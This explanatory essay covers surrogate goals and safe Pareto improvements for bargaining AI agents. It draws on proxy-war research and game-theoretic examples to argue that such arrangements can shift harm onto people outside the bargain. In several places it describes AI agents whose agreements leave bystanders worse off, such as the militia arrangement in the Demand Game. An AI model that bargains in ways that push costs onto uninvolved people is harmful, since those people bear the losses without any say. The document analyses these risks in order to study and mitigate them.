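# Harm to Third Parties from Surrogate Conflict between AI Agents

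## Surrogate goals, safe Pareto improvements and the people outside the bargain

AI agents that bargain on behalf of people, firms or states will sometimes fail to agree, and conflict can follow. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are two closely related proposals for making that conflict less destructive, whether or not anyone can prevent it.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a simple case. Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice announces that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on negative advertising about his business. Bob anticipated such threats and set up his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the advertising. So Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves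 the market, as he would have if it had given in to the original threat. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she burns $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

### How a surrogate goal works

A threat is an announcement that one party will harm another, in a way it would otherwise have no interest in doing, unless the other gives something up. Alice wants the market, not the advertising itself, and if her threat works she never pays for an advertisement. If it fails and she carries it out, she spends $100 after already failing to win the market, Bob loses customers, and both end up worse off than if she had made no threat.

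Even competent agents could get that far, partly because of timing. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can check what the other has done. Both demands then stand, although they add up to 120%. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different prior beliefs and so make incompatible demands.

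To see where the saving comes from, suppose Bob's place in the market is worth $200 to him, his departure is worth $200 to Alice, and the advertising would cause $500 of damage.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent gives in to either threat | +$200 | −$200 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertising | −$100 | −$500 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns the money | −$100 | $0 |

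If the agent gives in 60% of the time, Alice's threat is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80 to her, whichever form it takes. Bob's expected loss is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 500 = $320 when she threatens the advertising and 0.6 × 200 = $120 when she threatens to burn money. The $200 he saves comes from avoiding the advertising damage, not from Alice.

The threat Alice would otherwise have made is the default threat, and the threat to burn money is the surrogate threat. For the switch to work, the surrogate has to be harmless to Bob and as costly to Alice as the original. Bob's agent also has to yield to both equally often. If it yielded less often to the surrogate, Alice would go back to advertising, and if it yielded more often, Bob would be giving away his market. Alice also has to believe that these conditions hold, which is difficult because Bob could be pretending.

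Exact equality leaves Alice indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest the agent could also commit to giving in slightly less often to default threats. In DiGiovanni's version, Alice loses slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat, and it is just as likely to succeed, so she has a small reason of her own to prefer it.

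According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals there in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, describes an agent that wants to stay alive and adopts a further goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Such spheres almost never occur, so the new goal rarely interferes with the agent's other activities. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

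Baumann also argues that a surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive as they were before. A change that hurt threateners might provoke them to punish the target by harming what it originally cared about. A change that helped them would make extortion more rewarding. He acknowledges that the method solves only part of the problem, because the target can still lose resources by giving in, and a malicious agent can still use them to gain power.

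Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can be made into such agents. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a default threat and an equally damaging surrogate threat to burn money, and compared how often models gave in to each. Simply instructing the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) brought the two rates closest together. A procedure with three separate prompts did nearly as well and disturbed the models' other behavior least. The model first detects a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and finally answers the translation without being shown the surrogate. The models tested, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the ranking of methods may not last. The finding that such agents can be built probably will, at least for disputes this simple,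 in which one threatener faces one target who can only give in or refuse.

### What "safe" adds to a Pareto improvement

Surrogate goals belong to a wider class called safe Pareto improvements. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another for a group if no member of the group does worse under it. If y = (y₁, …, yₙ) lists what each of n players receives, then y is a Pareto improvement on y′ when yᵢ ≥ yᵢ′ for every player i. This is the weak form, which allows ties, while a strict improvement also makes at least one player better off.

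Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, apply this to players who hand a game over to representatives, who might be human negotiators or AI agents. Call the original game Γ. The players can jointly tell their representatives to play a modified game Γˢ instead, with fewer moves available and different payoffs attached to the outcomes. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the representatives would reach in the original game and Π(Γˢ) the outcome they would reach in the modified one. The players cannot predict either, and may not even be able to put probabilities on them. The modified game is a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, if

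u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u lists the utilities of the original players. These are the players' real interests, whatever payoffs they told their representatives to pursue. Bob's agent treats burned money as a disaster. Bob does not, and Bob's view is the one that counts in the formula.

The words "with certainty" matter because parties to an ordinary agreement must forecast what would happen without it, and rivals' forecasts often clash. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which each player would like to dare while the other swerves. If each player expects the other to back down, neither will agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, even though that looks fair. Each also has a motive to claim such confidence without feeling it.

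An SPI doesn't require a forecast of how the representatives will play, because it pairs each outcome of the original game with an outcome of the new game that is at least as good for every player. The representatives play the new game in the way that corresponds to how they would have played the original. In the advertising case, "gives in" pairs with "gives in", and "refuses, Alice advertises" pairs with "refuses, Alice burns money".

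This rests on two mild assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated move, one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that deleting such moves would not change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of each player's payoffs. "Safe" therefore means safe despite uncertainty about how the representatives will bargain, not necessarily safe for everyone concerned.

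The other main form of SPI is simulated conflict. The agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives a version with a lottery. Two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory hold a lottery for it, and each party's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war. The paper accordingly defines an SPI more broadly, as any transformation f of the players' strategies p such that U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p, with a strict gain for some player in at least one case.

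*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives a more abstract example of a contest, in which two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. They write their moves on paper, reveal them simultaneously, and carry out the real settlement they had assigned in advance to that combination of moves. If both choose diplomacy, each gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of the 2 it would get in the original game. If one claims the passage with its navy and the other only announces a claim, the loser gets 2 instead of 0 and the winner still gets 5.

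All these schemes are surrogate conflict arrangements, in which rivals replace a conflict with one that harms them less and honor its result. In the schemes described so far, the agents also ask for no more than they would have without the arrangement, a property DiGiovanni calls demand preservation.

### Who stands outside

The table of Alice's and Bob's payoffs has two columns. Other people live in their town.

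A principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI agent acts, as Bob is for his agent. A third party, or outsider, is any human or agent whom the outcome affects but who is neither a bargaining agent nor the principal of one. Some outsiders are humans who have no agent in the dispute, such as Bob's employees, his customers, and the publisher that would have sold Alice the advertising space. Others are AI agents that took no part, such as a purchasing agent that buys from Bob every week, or the agent of another shopkeeper whom Alice might threaten next. The principals of those agents are outsiders too. Although the other shopkeeper has an agent, she has no part in the bargaining between Alice and Bob. Having an agent might make it easier for her to join an arrangement later, an advantage Bob's employees lack if nobody negotiates for them.

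Whether an arrangement harms an outsider depends on what would have happened without it. Bob's customers may pay more if he leaves the market, but his agent gives in equally often with or without the surrogate goal, so the surrogate goal doesn't cause that loss. It changes the outcome only when the agent refuses. By default, the publisher then earns $100 and Bob's employees may lose hours as customers drift away. With the surrogate goal, the employees keep their hours but the publisher loses a sale, so some outsiders gain and others lose. This accounting is not in the paper, but it follows directly from the example.

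The formal definitions don't account for effects on outsiders, because the inequality above includes only the utilities of the n players. An SPI can therefore help or harm anyone else to any degree. Replacing a war with a lottery could save the lives of thousands of civilians who were never party to the dispute, but those lives would not count towards whether the arrangement is an SPI. An arrangement that moved the fighting onto someone else's land, as the sponsors of a proxy war do, could also be an SPI if it left no player worse off.

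Outsiders appear in this literature mostly as complications for the bargainers. Baumann considers a threatened person whose relatives also want her to live. A death threat puts pressure on the whole family, whereas a threat against her private surrogate goal puts pressure only on her, so the threatener may prefer the death threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) includes third parties' reactions among the disadvantages a threatener may face for carrying out a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues note in their conclusion that a default threat against one player may also affect another, while a simple surrogate threat would not. They raise this because it makes the right response harder to specify, and their experiments do not measure how the other player fares.

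Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the most direct statement about outsiders, but it concerns a special kind, an "outside bettor" who buys a financial contract from the players and receives a payment if the game ends badly. They say the contract is an ordinary gamble for the bettor, not an SPI, and they see no problem with this because outside parties have "no inherent stake in or control over the outcome". That seems right for someone who can decline to buy the contract. But Bob's employees have a stake in the outcome and no control over it, and nobody offers them a deal they could decline.

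The mathematics can take third parties into account. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) lets whoever picks the game judge a safe improvement by preferences other than the players' own, and those preferences could include the welfare of bystanders. But the bargainers usually pick the game themselves, and an arrangement can meet every condition they care about without anyone having considered how it affects others.

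Outsiders may gain whenever a harmless conflict replaces a destructive one, but they may also lose in four ways. Carrying out the surrogate threat or contest may itself hurt them. Threats may move from protected targets to unprotected ones. Conflict may become more frequent because it harms the bargainers less. Finally, the bargainers may secure peace by taking gains from people who never agreed to it.

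## How proxy war moves costs from patrons to bystanders

In a proxy war, a government (the patron, or sponsor) pursues a conflict by arming, paying or sheltering a force that is not its own (the proxy). States have fought this way often enough to leave a record of who was harmed. Surrogate conflict between AI agents is too new to have such a record. The research on proxy war does not discuss surrogate goals, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy.

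Suppose two governments both want influence over a third country, and that influence is worth 10 to either of them. Each has an even chance of winning a fight for it, and each would lose 8 in a direct war. Fighting is then worth 5 − 8 = −3 to each, so both leave the country alone. Now suppose each can back a local force instead by spending 2, with one arming the rebels and the other the local government. Fighting is now worth 5 − 2 = 3 to each, so both do it. Neither loses any soldiers of its own. The battles take place in the third country, and if its people suffer damage worth 20, they lose far more than the 6 that the patrons gain between them. The numbers are invented, but the patrons don't count this damage in their calculation, so they would make the same choice if it were 200.

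In another common version, a government supports rebels inside a rival state, and only the patron escapes the fighting. The rival government is a party to the dispute. Villagers near the front may be its citizens, but they have no more say in the dispute than villagers in a third country would.

### Delegation as a way to save

In *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, Salehyan (2010) explains why a government would delegate war to rebels instead of attacking with its own army. He uses principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) that knows more about the job and may have its own ideas about how to do it. Delegating saves the principal money and effort but gives it less control.

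A state that fights through proxies avoids large burdens of war. It doesn't lose its own soldiers, so it doesn't face a public tired of casualties. Its proxies already know the terrain and the population, which an invading army has to work to learn. It can leave the proxies to govern whatever they capture. Other governments tend to object less, too. When Colombia attacked a rebel base inside Ecuador in 2008, governments in the region promptly condemned the raid, but they did not condemn Venezuela and Ecuador over evidence that the two had supported the rebels.

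Only some of these savings are cost externalization, in which the patron reduces its own burden by increasing that of someone who did not agree to it. Local knowledge reduces the total effort an operation takes. Casualties are transferred, since somebody still has to fight. Escaping blame spares the patron a penalty without reducing or moving the harm. Salehyan does not sort the savings this way because he asks what the patron gains.

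State support for rebel groups is common. Salehyan counts 285 rebel groups active since 1945, of which 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link to a foreign government and another 30 had an alleged one. In *Forum*, a collection of short essays on delegated war (Karlén, Rauta and colleagues, 2021), Belgin San-Akca reports that 52% of 537 armed groups that emerged between 1946 and 2019 received state support. Support is broader than delegation, which also requires the patron to have some say over what the rebels do, so neither figure is a count of proxy wars in the strict sense.

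Patrons sometimes regret the loss of control. Jordan hosted Palestinian fighters in the 1960s but moved to expel them in 1970, after they had set up checkpoints, collected taxes and provoked Israeli reprisals. Rwanda helped Laurent Kabila take power in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but he then expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed Rwanda's enemies. Salehyan suggests that patrons guard against this by giving a rebel group enough support to survive but too little to win. A patron that mainly wants to weaken its rival may accept a long, small war, even though the people who live where it is fought have good reason to want it to end.

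Other research also suggests that foreign support can prolong wars. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, found that wars are less likely to end when rebels receive money and guns from abroad. They argue that rebels can use such aid in many ways, so the government can't judge how strong the rebels have become, which makes a settlement harder to reach. Han and Keskin (2025), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, cite earlier findings that civil wars also tend to last longer when foreign states support both sides.

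Andreas Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli extend the idea beyond rebels. *Surrogate War and the Illusion of State-Centrism* (Krieg, 2016) describes states shifting the burden of war to a deputy. Krieg and Rickli's later book, *Surrogate Warfare*, treats machines as well as people as possible deputies. *The transformation of warfare in the 21st century* (2019), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, where Rickli works, summarizes their definition as the outsourcing of any strategic, operational or tactical burden, in whole or in part, to human or technological substitutes in order to minimize the costs of war. This definition includes militias, armed drones and online propaganda campaigns.

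The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz described war as a relationship between a state, its soldiers and its people. According to Williams's (2020) review of *Surrogate Warfare*, Krieg and Rickli start from this triangle and argue that surrogates move many of war's most serious costs outside it. The proxy's fighters and the people among whom they fight are outside the triangle.

"Surrogate" here means the party that fights on the patron's behalf, not a substitute target, as it does in "surrogate goal".

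### A ledger for Sierra Leone

The civil war in Sierra Leone shows how proxy war can shift harm from patrons to bystanders. The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) began its rebellion in 1991 with the support of Charles Taylor in neighboring Liberia. At the time, Taylor led his own rebel army, the National Patriotic Front of Liberia (NPFL), and he became Liberia's president in 1997. Salehyan dates the Liberian support from 1991 to 2002. Karlén and colleagues list Sierra Leone, in turn, among the neighbors that backed rebels in Liberia.

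The death counts come from *Diplomatic Statements and the Strategic Use of Terrorism in Civil Wars* (Levy, Dudley and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research project that records deaths in organized violence.

| | What the record shows | Compared with a direct invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Patron (Taylor's Liberia) | The cost of supplying the RUF, and two minor military disputes with Sierra Leone, in 1991 and 1999 | Avoids most combat losses and the cost of occupation |
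| Proxy fighter (RUF) | An unknown share of roughly 5,750 deaths | Does the fighting, in return for weapons and money |
| Local civilian | 5,986 people killed deliberately by the RUF, 1991–2001 | Unclear, since an invasion would also have killed civilians |

The figure of 5,750 is inferred from Levy and colleagues' report that civilians made up 51% of the RUF's total casualties, which implies about 11,740 deaths in all. The 5,750 who were not civilians were presumably mostly fighters, but the total does not separate the RUF's dead from their opponents'. The civilian figure is a minimum because it leaves out people who died in crossfire or from hunger and disease, as well as those who survived with terrible injuries. The distinction between fighter and bystander is also unclear, because the RUF filled its ranks partly by abducting children.

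The patron's costs here are those borne by Taylor and his circle, not by Liberians in general. Taylor's NPFL killed 6,064 civilians between 1989 and 1996, nearly the same number as the RUF. Taylor's own costs continued after the war, when an international court convicted him over crimes committed in Sierra Leone.

How much of this harm the patron caused depends on what would have happened otherwise. In 1991 Taylor was still fighting to control Liberia, and a full-scale invasion of Sierra Leone may never have been realistic. If the alternative was a smaller rebellion or none, his support for the RUF added to the suffering of Sierra Leone's civilians rather than merely redirecting it. But Sierra Leoneans had grievances of their own, and some of the killing might have happened without him. More generally, *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (2024) finds that sponsorship and civil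 war go together, but that sponsorship adds little to predictions of which groups will escalate. The evidence fits the view that a group's own organization both helps it attract a sponsor and makes it more likely to escalate.

The standard data on international conflict count only threats and uses of force between the armed forces of recognized states. Salehyan points out that by this measure Liberia and Sierra Leone were at peace for nearly the whole period, although Liberia was supplying a rebellion that wrecked Sierra Leone. The definition of an SPI has a similar gap because it considers only the players.

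### What foreign support does to the treatment of civilians

Moving a war onto someone else's land exposes the people who live there to the fighting. Foreign support could also change how the fighters treat them. A rebel group that lives off the local population needs people's food, taxes, recruits and silence, and has to offer something in return. Foreign funding makes a group less dependent on these things, so it loses less by abusing people.

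Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood tested this argument in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014), using data on foreign support for rebel groups and on the deliberate killing of civilians (one-sided violence). Summarizing the results in the essays that Karlén and colleagues collected, Salehyan wrote that groups with state support were more likely to kill civilians, although democratic sponsors tended to restrain the groups they funded.

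In *Arming the Opposition*, Wood explains why the type of sponsor should matter. Democratic leaders answer to courts, legislators and voters, and human rights organizations can embarrass a government by publicizing what its clients do. These pressures give democratic governments reasons to turn away the most brutal groups and discipline the ones they support, but they are far from reliable. In the 1980s the Reagan administration backed the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels with a record of serious abuses. The US Congress responded by banning military aid to them, but the administration kept funding them in secret.

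Later studies complicate the main finding. Levy and colleagues studied civil wars between 1975 and 2009 and found that rebels who received material support generally directed a smaller share of their attacks at civilians, although not every kind of support had this effect. Their explanation is that almost any armed group can attack civilians, while attacking soldiers takes better weapons. Support makes the harder target cheaper. In their model, m is the cost of attacking soldiers relative to that of attacking civilians, p is the amount of foreign support, and the rebels divide their attacks so as to keep costs down. The share that falls on civilians works out as

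m / (1 + m + p).

With m = 1 and no support, half of all attacks hit civilians. With p = 1, a third do.

A smaller share can still mean more victims. If the group carried out 100 attacks before it received support and 200 afterwards, attacks on civilians would rise from 50 to about 67. Levy and colleagues note that most earlier studies measured the absolute level of violence against civilians, so their result and the 2014 result could both be true. The absolute level matters more than the share to someone living in the war zone.

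In *Committed sponsors*, Stein (2022) found that between 1989 and 2018, rebels with open support from a patron were less likely to target civilians than rebels with only covert support, and targeted them less extensively. He expects sponsors to avoid openly backing groups already known for atrocities, and to watch those they back openly more closely. Covert support was still the norm throughout the period. Salehyan counts secrecy among the advantages for a patron, but it is associated with worse treatment of civilians.

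However, Huang and Sullivan (2021), in *Arms for education*, found that rebels who receive foreign money, weapons or training are significantly more likely to provide schooling and health care, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a funded group simply stops needing civilians. Stein also cites studies that found no significant link between foreign support and coercion of civilians. Overall, the research does not show that outside money reliably makes rebels crueler. There is more consistent evidence that foreign money and weapons make wars less likely to end, and a longer war can harm bystanders even if the fighters behave no worse.

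### If the alternative was nuclear war

The best argument for proxy war from a bystander's point of view is that it may have helped prevent a nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in many countries and never fought each other openly. A nuclear war between them could have killed enormous numbers of people in countries that had no part in the dispute, through fallout, failed harvests and the collapse of trade. San-Akca expects states in the nuclear era to keep working with armed groups because they want to avoid direct war.

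Let N be the number of outsiders a nuclear war would kill and h the number the proxy wars kill. Let q₀ be the chance of nuclear war if the patrons cannot use proxies, and q₁ the chance if they can. Proxy war reduces expected deaths among outsiders if

(q₀ − q₁) × N > h.

If N were 100 million and h were 1 million, proxy war would have to lower the chance of nuclear war by more than one percentage point. That threshold is low, so the argument deserves to be taken seriously.

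Proxy war moves harm from patrons to bystanders only if the patrons would otherwise have fought each other. Salehyan's account gives some reason to doubt that they would have, because he expects governments to use proxies when the stakes are relatively low and to send their own forces when vital territory or an imminent threat is involved. A government that cares too little about a country to invade it might well do nothing if it had no proxy to support. Then q₀ is hardly larger than q₁, and the proxy war harms the people of that country while barely reducing the risk of war between the patrons. This happens in the invented example above, where both governments would have stayed out.

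Proxy wars can also draw patrons in, which would make q₁ the larger number. The target of a rebellion may retaliate against the rebels' sponsor. Salehyan points out that several full-scale international wars, including the one in the Congo, began with foreign support for rebels. In 2010 he cited Iran and Israel as rivals whose forces had never clashed directly, but they have since exchanged missiles and air strikes. But Stein cites the political scientist Austin Carson's argument that secrecy helps to contain escalation, because patron and target can both know what is happening while the public and other governments do not. The superpowers never fought each other directly in the Cold War, which fits the case for proxy war, but we cannot tell from one history what would have happened without proxies. Nuclear deterrence may have made the smaller wars more likely, a possibility political scientists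 discuss as the stability–instability paradox.

Even if the inequality holds, outsiders gain only on average. A nuclear war could have killed people all over the world, while the people who died in the proxy wars lived in places like Angola and Afghanistan. Outsiders don't get the certainty that an SPI gives the players, because a proxy war leaves the people living on the battlefield worse off whenever the patrons would have kept the peace anyway.

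The argument also does not show that the harm was necessary. It compares the proxy wars with a nuclear war, but patrons had options in between. They could have settled more disputes, supplied less fungible aid, or dropped clients that massacred civilians. Patrons can sometimes restrain a proxy without going to war. In January 2009 Rwanda arrested Laurent Nkunda, a Congolese rebel leader, after reports of extensive human rights abuses by his forces. Patrons could have avoided some of h without obviously raising the risk of nuclear war, and the inequality does not justify that part.

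### What carries over to AI agents

A proxy war necessarily has victims, because a proxy gives its patron leverage only by doing real damage to the rival. A surrogate goal is meant to avoid such harm, and ideally it has no victims. A surrogate threat, such as Alice's threat to burn $100, gets its leverage from the way the target has set up its agent, so it can work without anyone being hurt.

A simulated contest is worthwhile because the parties agree to honor its result. Proxy war also lacks this agreement, so a patron whose proxy loses can send more weapons, find another militia or invade. Some patrons have ended up worse off than if they had stayed out, as Rwanda may have by backing Kabila, so proxy war is not a safe Pareto improvement even for the governments that choose it.

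The limits of patrons' accounts do carry over to AI agents. The two governments in the invented example could not tell from their gain of 6 how much outsiders had lost. If a surrogate conflict arrangement saved the principals of AI agents money, they could not tell from their savings how much outsiders had lost either.

The effect of secrecy may also carry over to AI agents, though this is an extrapolation from Stein's results on rebels. A firm has a reason to keep its AI agent from harming bystanders if it expects customers and regulators to trace the agent's conduct back to it. It has less reason to do so if it can run the agent anonymously or through intermediaries.

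AI also appears in the literature on surrogate warfare as a possible fighter. In GCSP's *Surrogate warfare and the transformation of war in the 2020s* (2021), Rickli argues that technology has become a surrogate in its own right and expects advances in AI to produce more such machines. In the ledger for Sierra Leone, replacing the RUF's fighters with autonomous weapons would have emptied the middle row and spared the children whom the RUF forced to fight. The row for local civilians would still have depended on where the weapons fired and at whom.

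## Why an improvement for every bargainer can be a loss for outsiders

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduce safe Pareto improvements with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and the "sparsely populated desert" between them. Neither country wanted the desert until geologists found oil there. Now both want to annex it, which could lead to war. The model has no payoff for the people who live in the desert. If we add one, we can construct an arrangement that never makes either country worse off or the inhabitants better off.

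### The Demand Game

Each country decides whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other, and whether to raise an army. If both raise armies, the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. A country can also go without an army and, if it wants the desert, send only its leader to claim it. If only one country has an army, it invades the other, and the invader gets 5 while the victim gets −5. If neither has an army, the payoffs are the same as in the table, except that when both demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1 instead of −3.

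Both countries would be safer if neither had an army, but neither can safely disarm alone. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission and doesn't know what the commission will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the parliaments give their commissions matching instructions. Under these instructions, a commission may not raise an army, so it can only send its leader or send no one, and it must treat a clash between the two leaders as a war worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament has given the same one. Without this condition, a country could wait for its rival to disarm and then invade.

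The proof that this is an SPI uses the two assumptions about representatives. The first is that they ignore strictly dominated moves. Here, a country is better off with an army than without one, whatever the other country does, so the commissions would always raise armies by default. Deleting the other options leaves the game in the table above.

The second is that representatives play isomorphic games the same way. Games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. The game in the instructions has the same numbers in the same places as the table, so a commission that would have demanded the desert with an army now demands it with a leader. Each outcome of the original game therefore has a counterpart in the new one. War corresponds to a clash of leaders, which the commissions treat as −3 but is actually worth 1 to each country. The other payoffs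 stay the same. Neither country can do worse than in the original game, and both do better if that game would have ended in war.

To show that the two assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a commission with a book that puts all isomorphic games on the same page. The commission crosses out dominated moves, looks up the remaining game and follows the instructions on its page. Real decision makers may be less mechanical. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the names of moves can matter, and that deleting dominated moves is doubtful if representatives can make further commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. A commission that hesitated to send soldiers into villages might not hesitate to send a leader, and might then make more demands than before.

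### Giving the inhabitants a payoff

Suppose the inhabitants lose 10 if two armies fight over the desert, 1 if one country takes it unopposed, and nothing if neither country demands it. With leaders only, they lose nothing if both countries demand the desert, but still lose 1 if only one does. These numbers are illustrative, and the inhabitants have no moves in the game.

Suppose the countries could also sponsor local militias instead of sending leaders, as patrons do in a proxy war. The original game does not include this option. The inhabitants lose 12 if the militias fight and 4 if one militia takes the desert unopposed. Each country gets −1 if the militias fight and its usual payoff otherwise. Suppose also that an army defeats a militia as easily as it defeats a country with no defenses. Sponsoring a militia is then a dominated move, just as sending a leader is, and the parliaments can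 use the same kind of instruction, telling the commissions not to raise armies and to treat a fight between militias as a war worth −3.

To work out averages, we need to know how often each country makes a demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't assume a frequency, but they note that the game has a single symmetric equilibrium. If the other country demands the desert with probability p, then demanding it is worth −3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 5p, and refraining is worth 1 − p. These are equal when p = 1/4, so in equilibrium both countries make a demand one time in 16, exactly one does so six times in 16, and neither does so nine times in 16.

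| | Both demand | One demands | Neither demands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country, armies | −3 | 2 or 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Each country, leaders only | 1 | 2 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each country, militias | −1 | 2 or 0 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Inhabitants, armies | −10 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Inhabitants, leaders only | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Inhabitants, militias | −12 | −4 | 0 | −2.25 |

Militias raise each country's average payoff by 0.125 but lower the inhabitants' average payoff from −1 to −2.25. Sending only leaders raises each country's average payoff by 0.25 and also raises the inhabitants', to −0.375. Both arrangements are SPIs for the two countries.

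The averages depend on how often the countries make demands, but the direction of the effect doesn't. Militias are worse for the inhabitants than armies if either country makes a demand, and no different if neither does. The inhabitants therefore can't gain from the use of militias, however the commissions play, and the countries can't lose from it.

Most of the extra harm occurs when the countries gain nothing from the militias. The inhabitants lose an extra 1.25 on average, and 1.125 of this comes from cases where only one country demands the desert. In those cases both countries get what they would have got with armies. If the countries could compare demands before deciding whom to send, they could use militias only when both demand the desert. That would avoid 90% of the extra harm without leaving either country worse off, but their payoffs give them no reason to do so.

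The militia arrangement could also be stable. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that rational players can sustain any SPI with contracts that refer to each other, as long as default play gives each player at least the minimum it could secure against a hostile opponent. Each contract commits its player to follow the SPI if the other player's contract matches it, and otherwise to hold the other player to that minimum. So neither country can gain by backing out. The inhabitants are not parties to the contracts, so they cannot end the arrangement by withdrawing consent.

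### An SPI that includes outsiders

Call an arrangement an outsider-inclusive SPI if it is an SPI for the players and also leaves every listed third party at least as well off. This is not an established term, and what follows extends Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition. If uᵢ is the payoff of player i and wₖ is the payoff of outsider k, the modified game Γˢ has to satisfy

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every player i, and

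wₖ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ wₖ(Π(Γ)) for every listed outsider k,

with certainty in both cases. As before, Π stands for the outcome the representatives reach. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's later framework, which allows any ordering of outcomes, the Demand Game needs one inequality for each country, and the inhabitants simply add a third.

Comparing each outcome with its counterpart shows whether the inhabitants' inequality holds. It holds for leaders, because 0 is better than −10 and the other payoffs don't change, but not for militias, because −12 is worse than −10 and −4 is worse than −1.

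Listing the inhabitants as a third player can impose too strict a condition. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of an SPI, each player's new payoffs must be a rescaling of the old ones, so that a payoff of v becomes mv + b, where m is positive. In their example of a dispute over an Arctic seaway, v becomes 0.6v + 2 for both countries. Rescaling keeps the players' incentives the same, so they have no reason to choose differently.

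If an outsider makes no choices, an arrangement doesn't need to preserve the outsider's incentives. It only needs to make each new outcome at least as good for the outsider as the one it replaces. For example, an arrangement might raise a foreign shipping company's payoff from −20 to −12 if there is a naval battle, and leave its other possible payoffs, −2 and 0, unchanged. No rescaling of the company's payoffs produces that change, so the arrangement would fail if the company counted as a player, even though it can only help the company.

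People in a real desert could flee, hide or fight back. If their response affects only themselves, their payoffs can include its effects and the inequality is still enough. But if they would sabotage oil wells held by a militia and not wells held by an army, that would change the countries' payoffs and perhaps their decisions, so the inhabitants would have to count as players.

The seaway dispute shows that a published SPI can raise the same problem. In the original game, the countries share control of the seaway if both choose diplomacy. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's SPI, they share control only a fifth of the time, and otherwise one of them, chosen at random, takes the whole seaway with its navy. Both countries do better on average because sole control is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser.

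Ships from other countries have no payoff in this model either. If they prefer a shared seaway to one controlled by a single navy, they lose from the arrangement when both countries choose diplomacy. They gain when both countries send their navies, because a battle then happens only five times in eight. They could gain on average if battles were likely enough, but the arrangement would still not be an outsider-inclusive SPI.

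### When including outsiders is costly

Requiring that SPIs not hurt outsiders can rule out some SPIs but cannot create new ones. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider players who can credibly reveal how they would have played and agree to act on that information. An SPI then exists whenever the game still has an outcome that can be Pareto-improved after dominated moves are removed. If outsiders are included, that improvement must not hurt them either.

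In the Demand Game, war is the only outcome that leaves room for improvement, so any SPI that benefits the countries has to replace it. If an arms dealer in a third country earns 2 from the war and is on the list, every arrangement that prevents the war fails unless she is compensated. The inhabitants would also block every improvement if militias were the only alternative to armies. More generally, if the payoffs of players and listed outsiders add up to the same total in every outcome, the players can't gain without someone on the list losing. This is nearly the case when two firms end a price war at their customers' expense.

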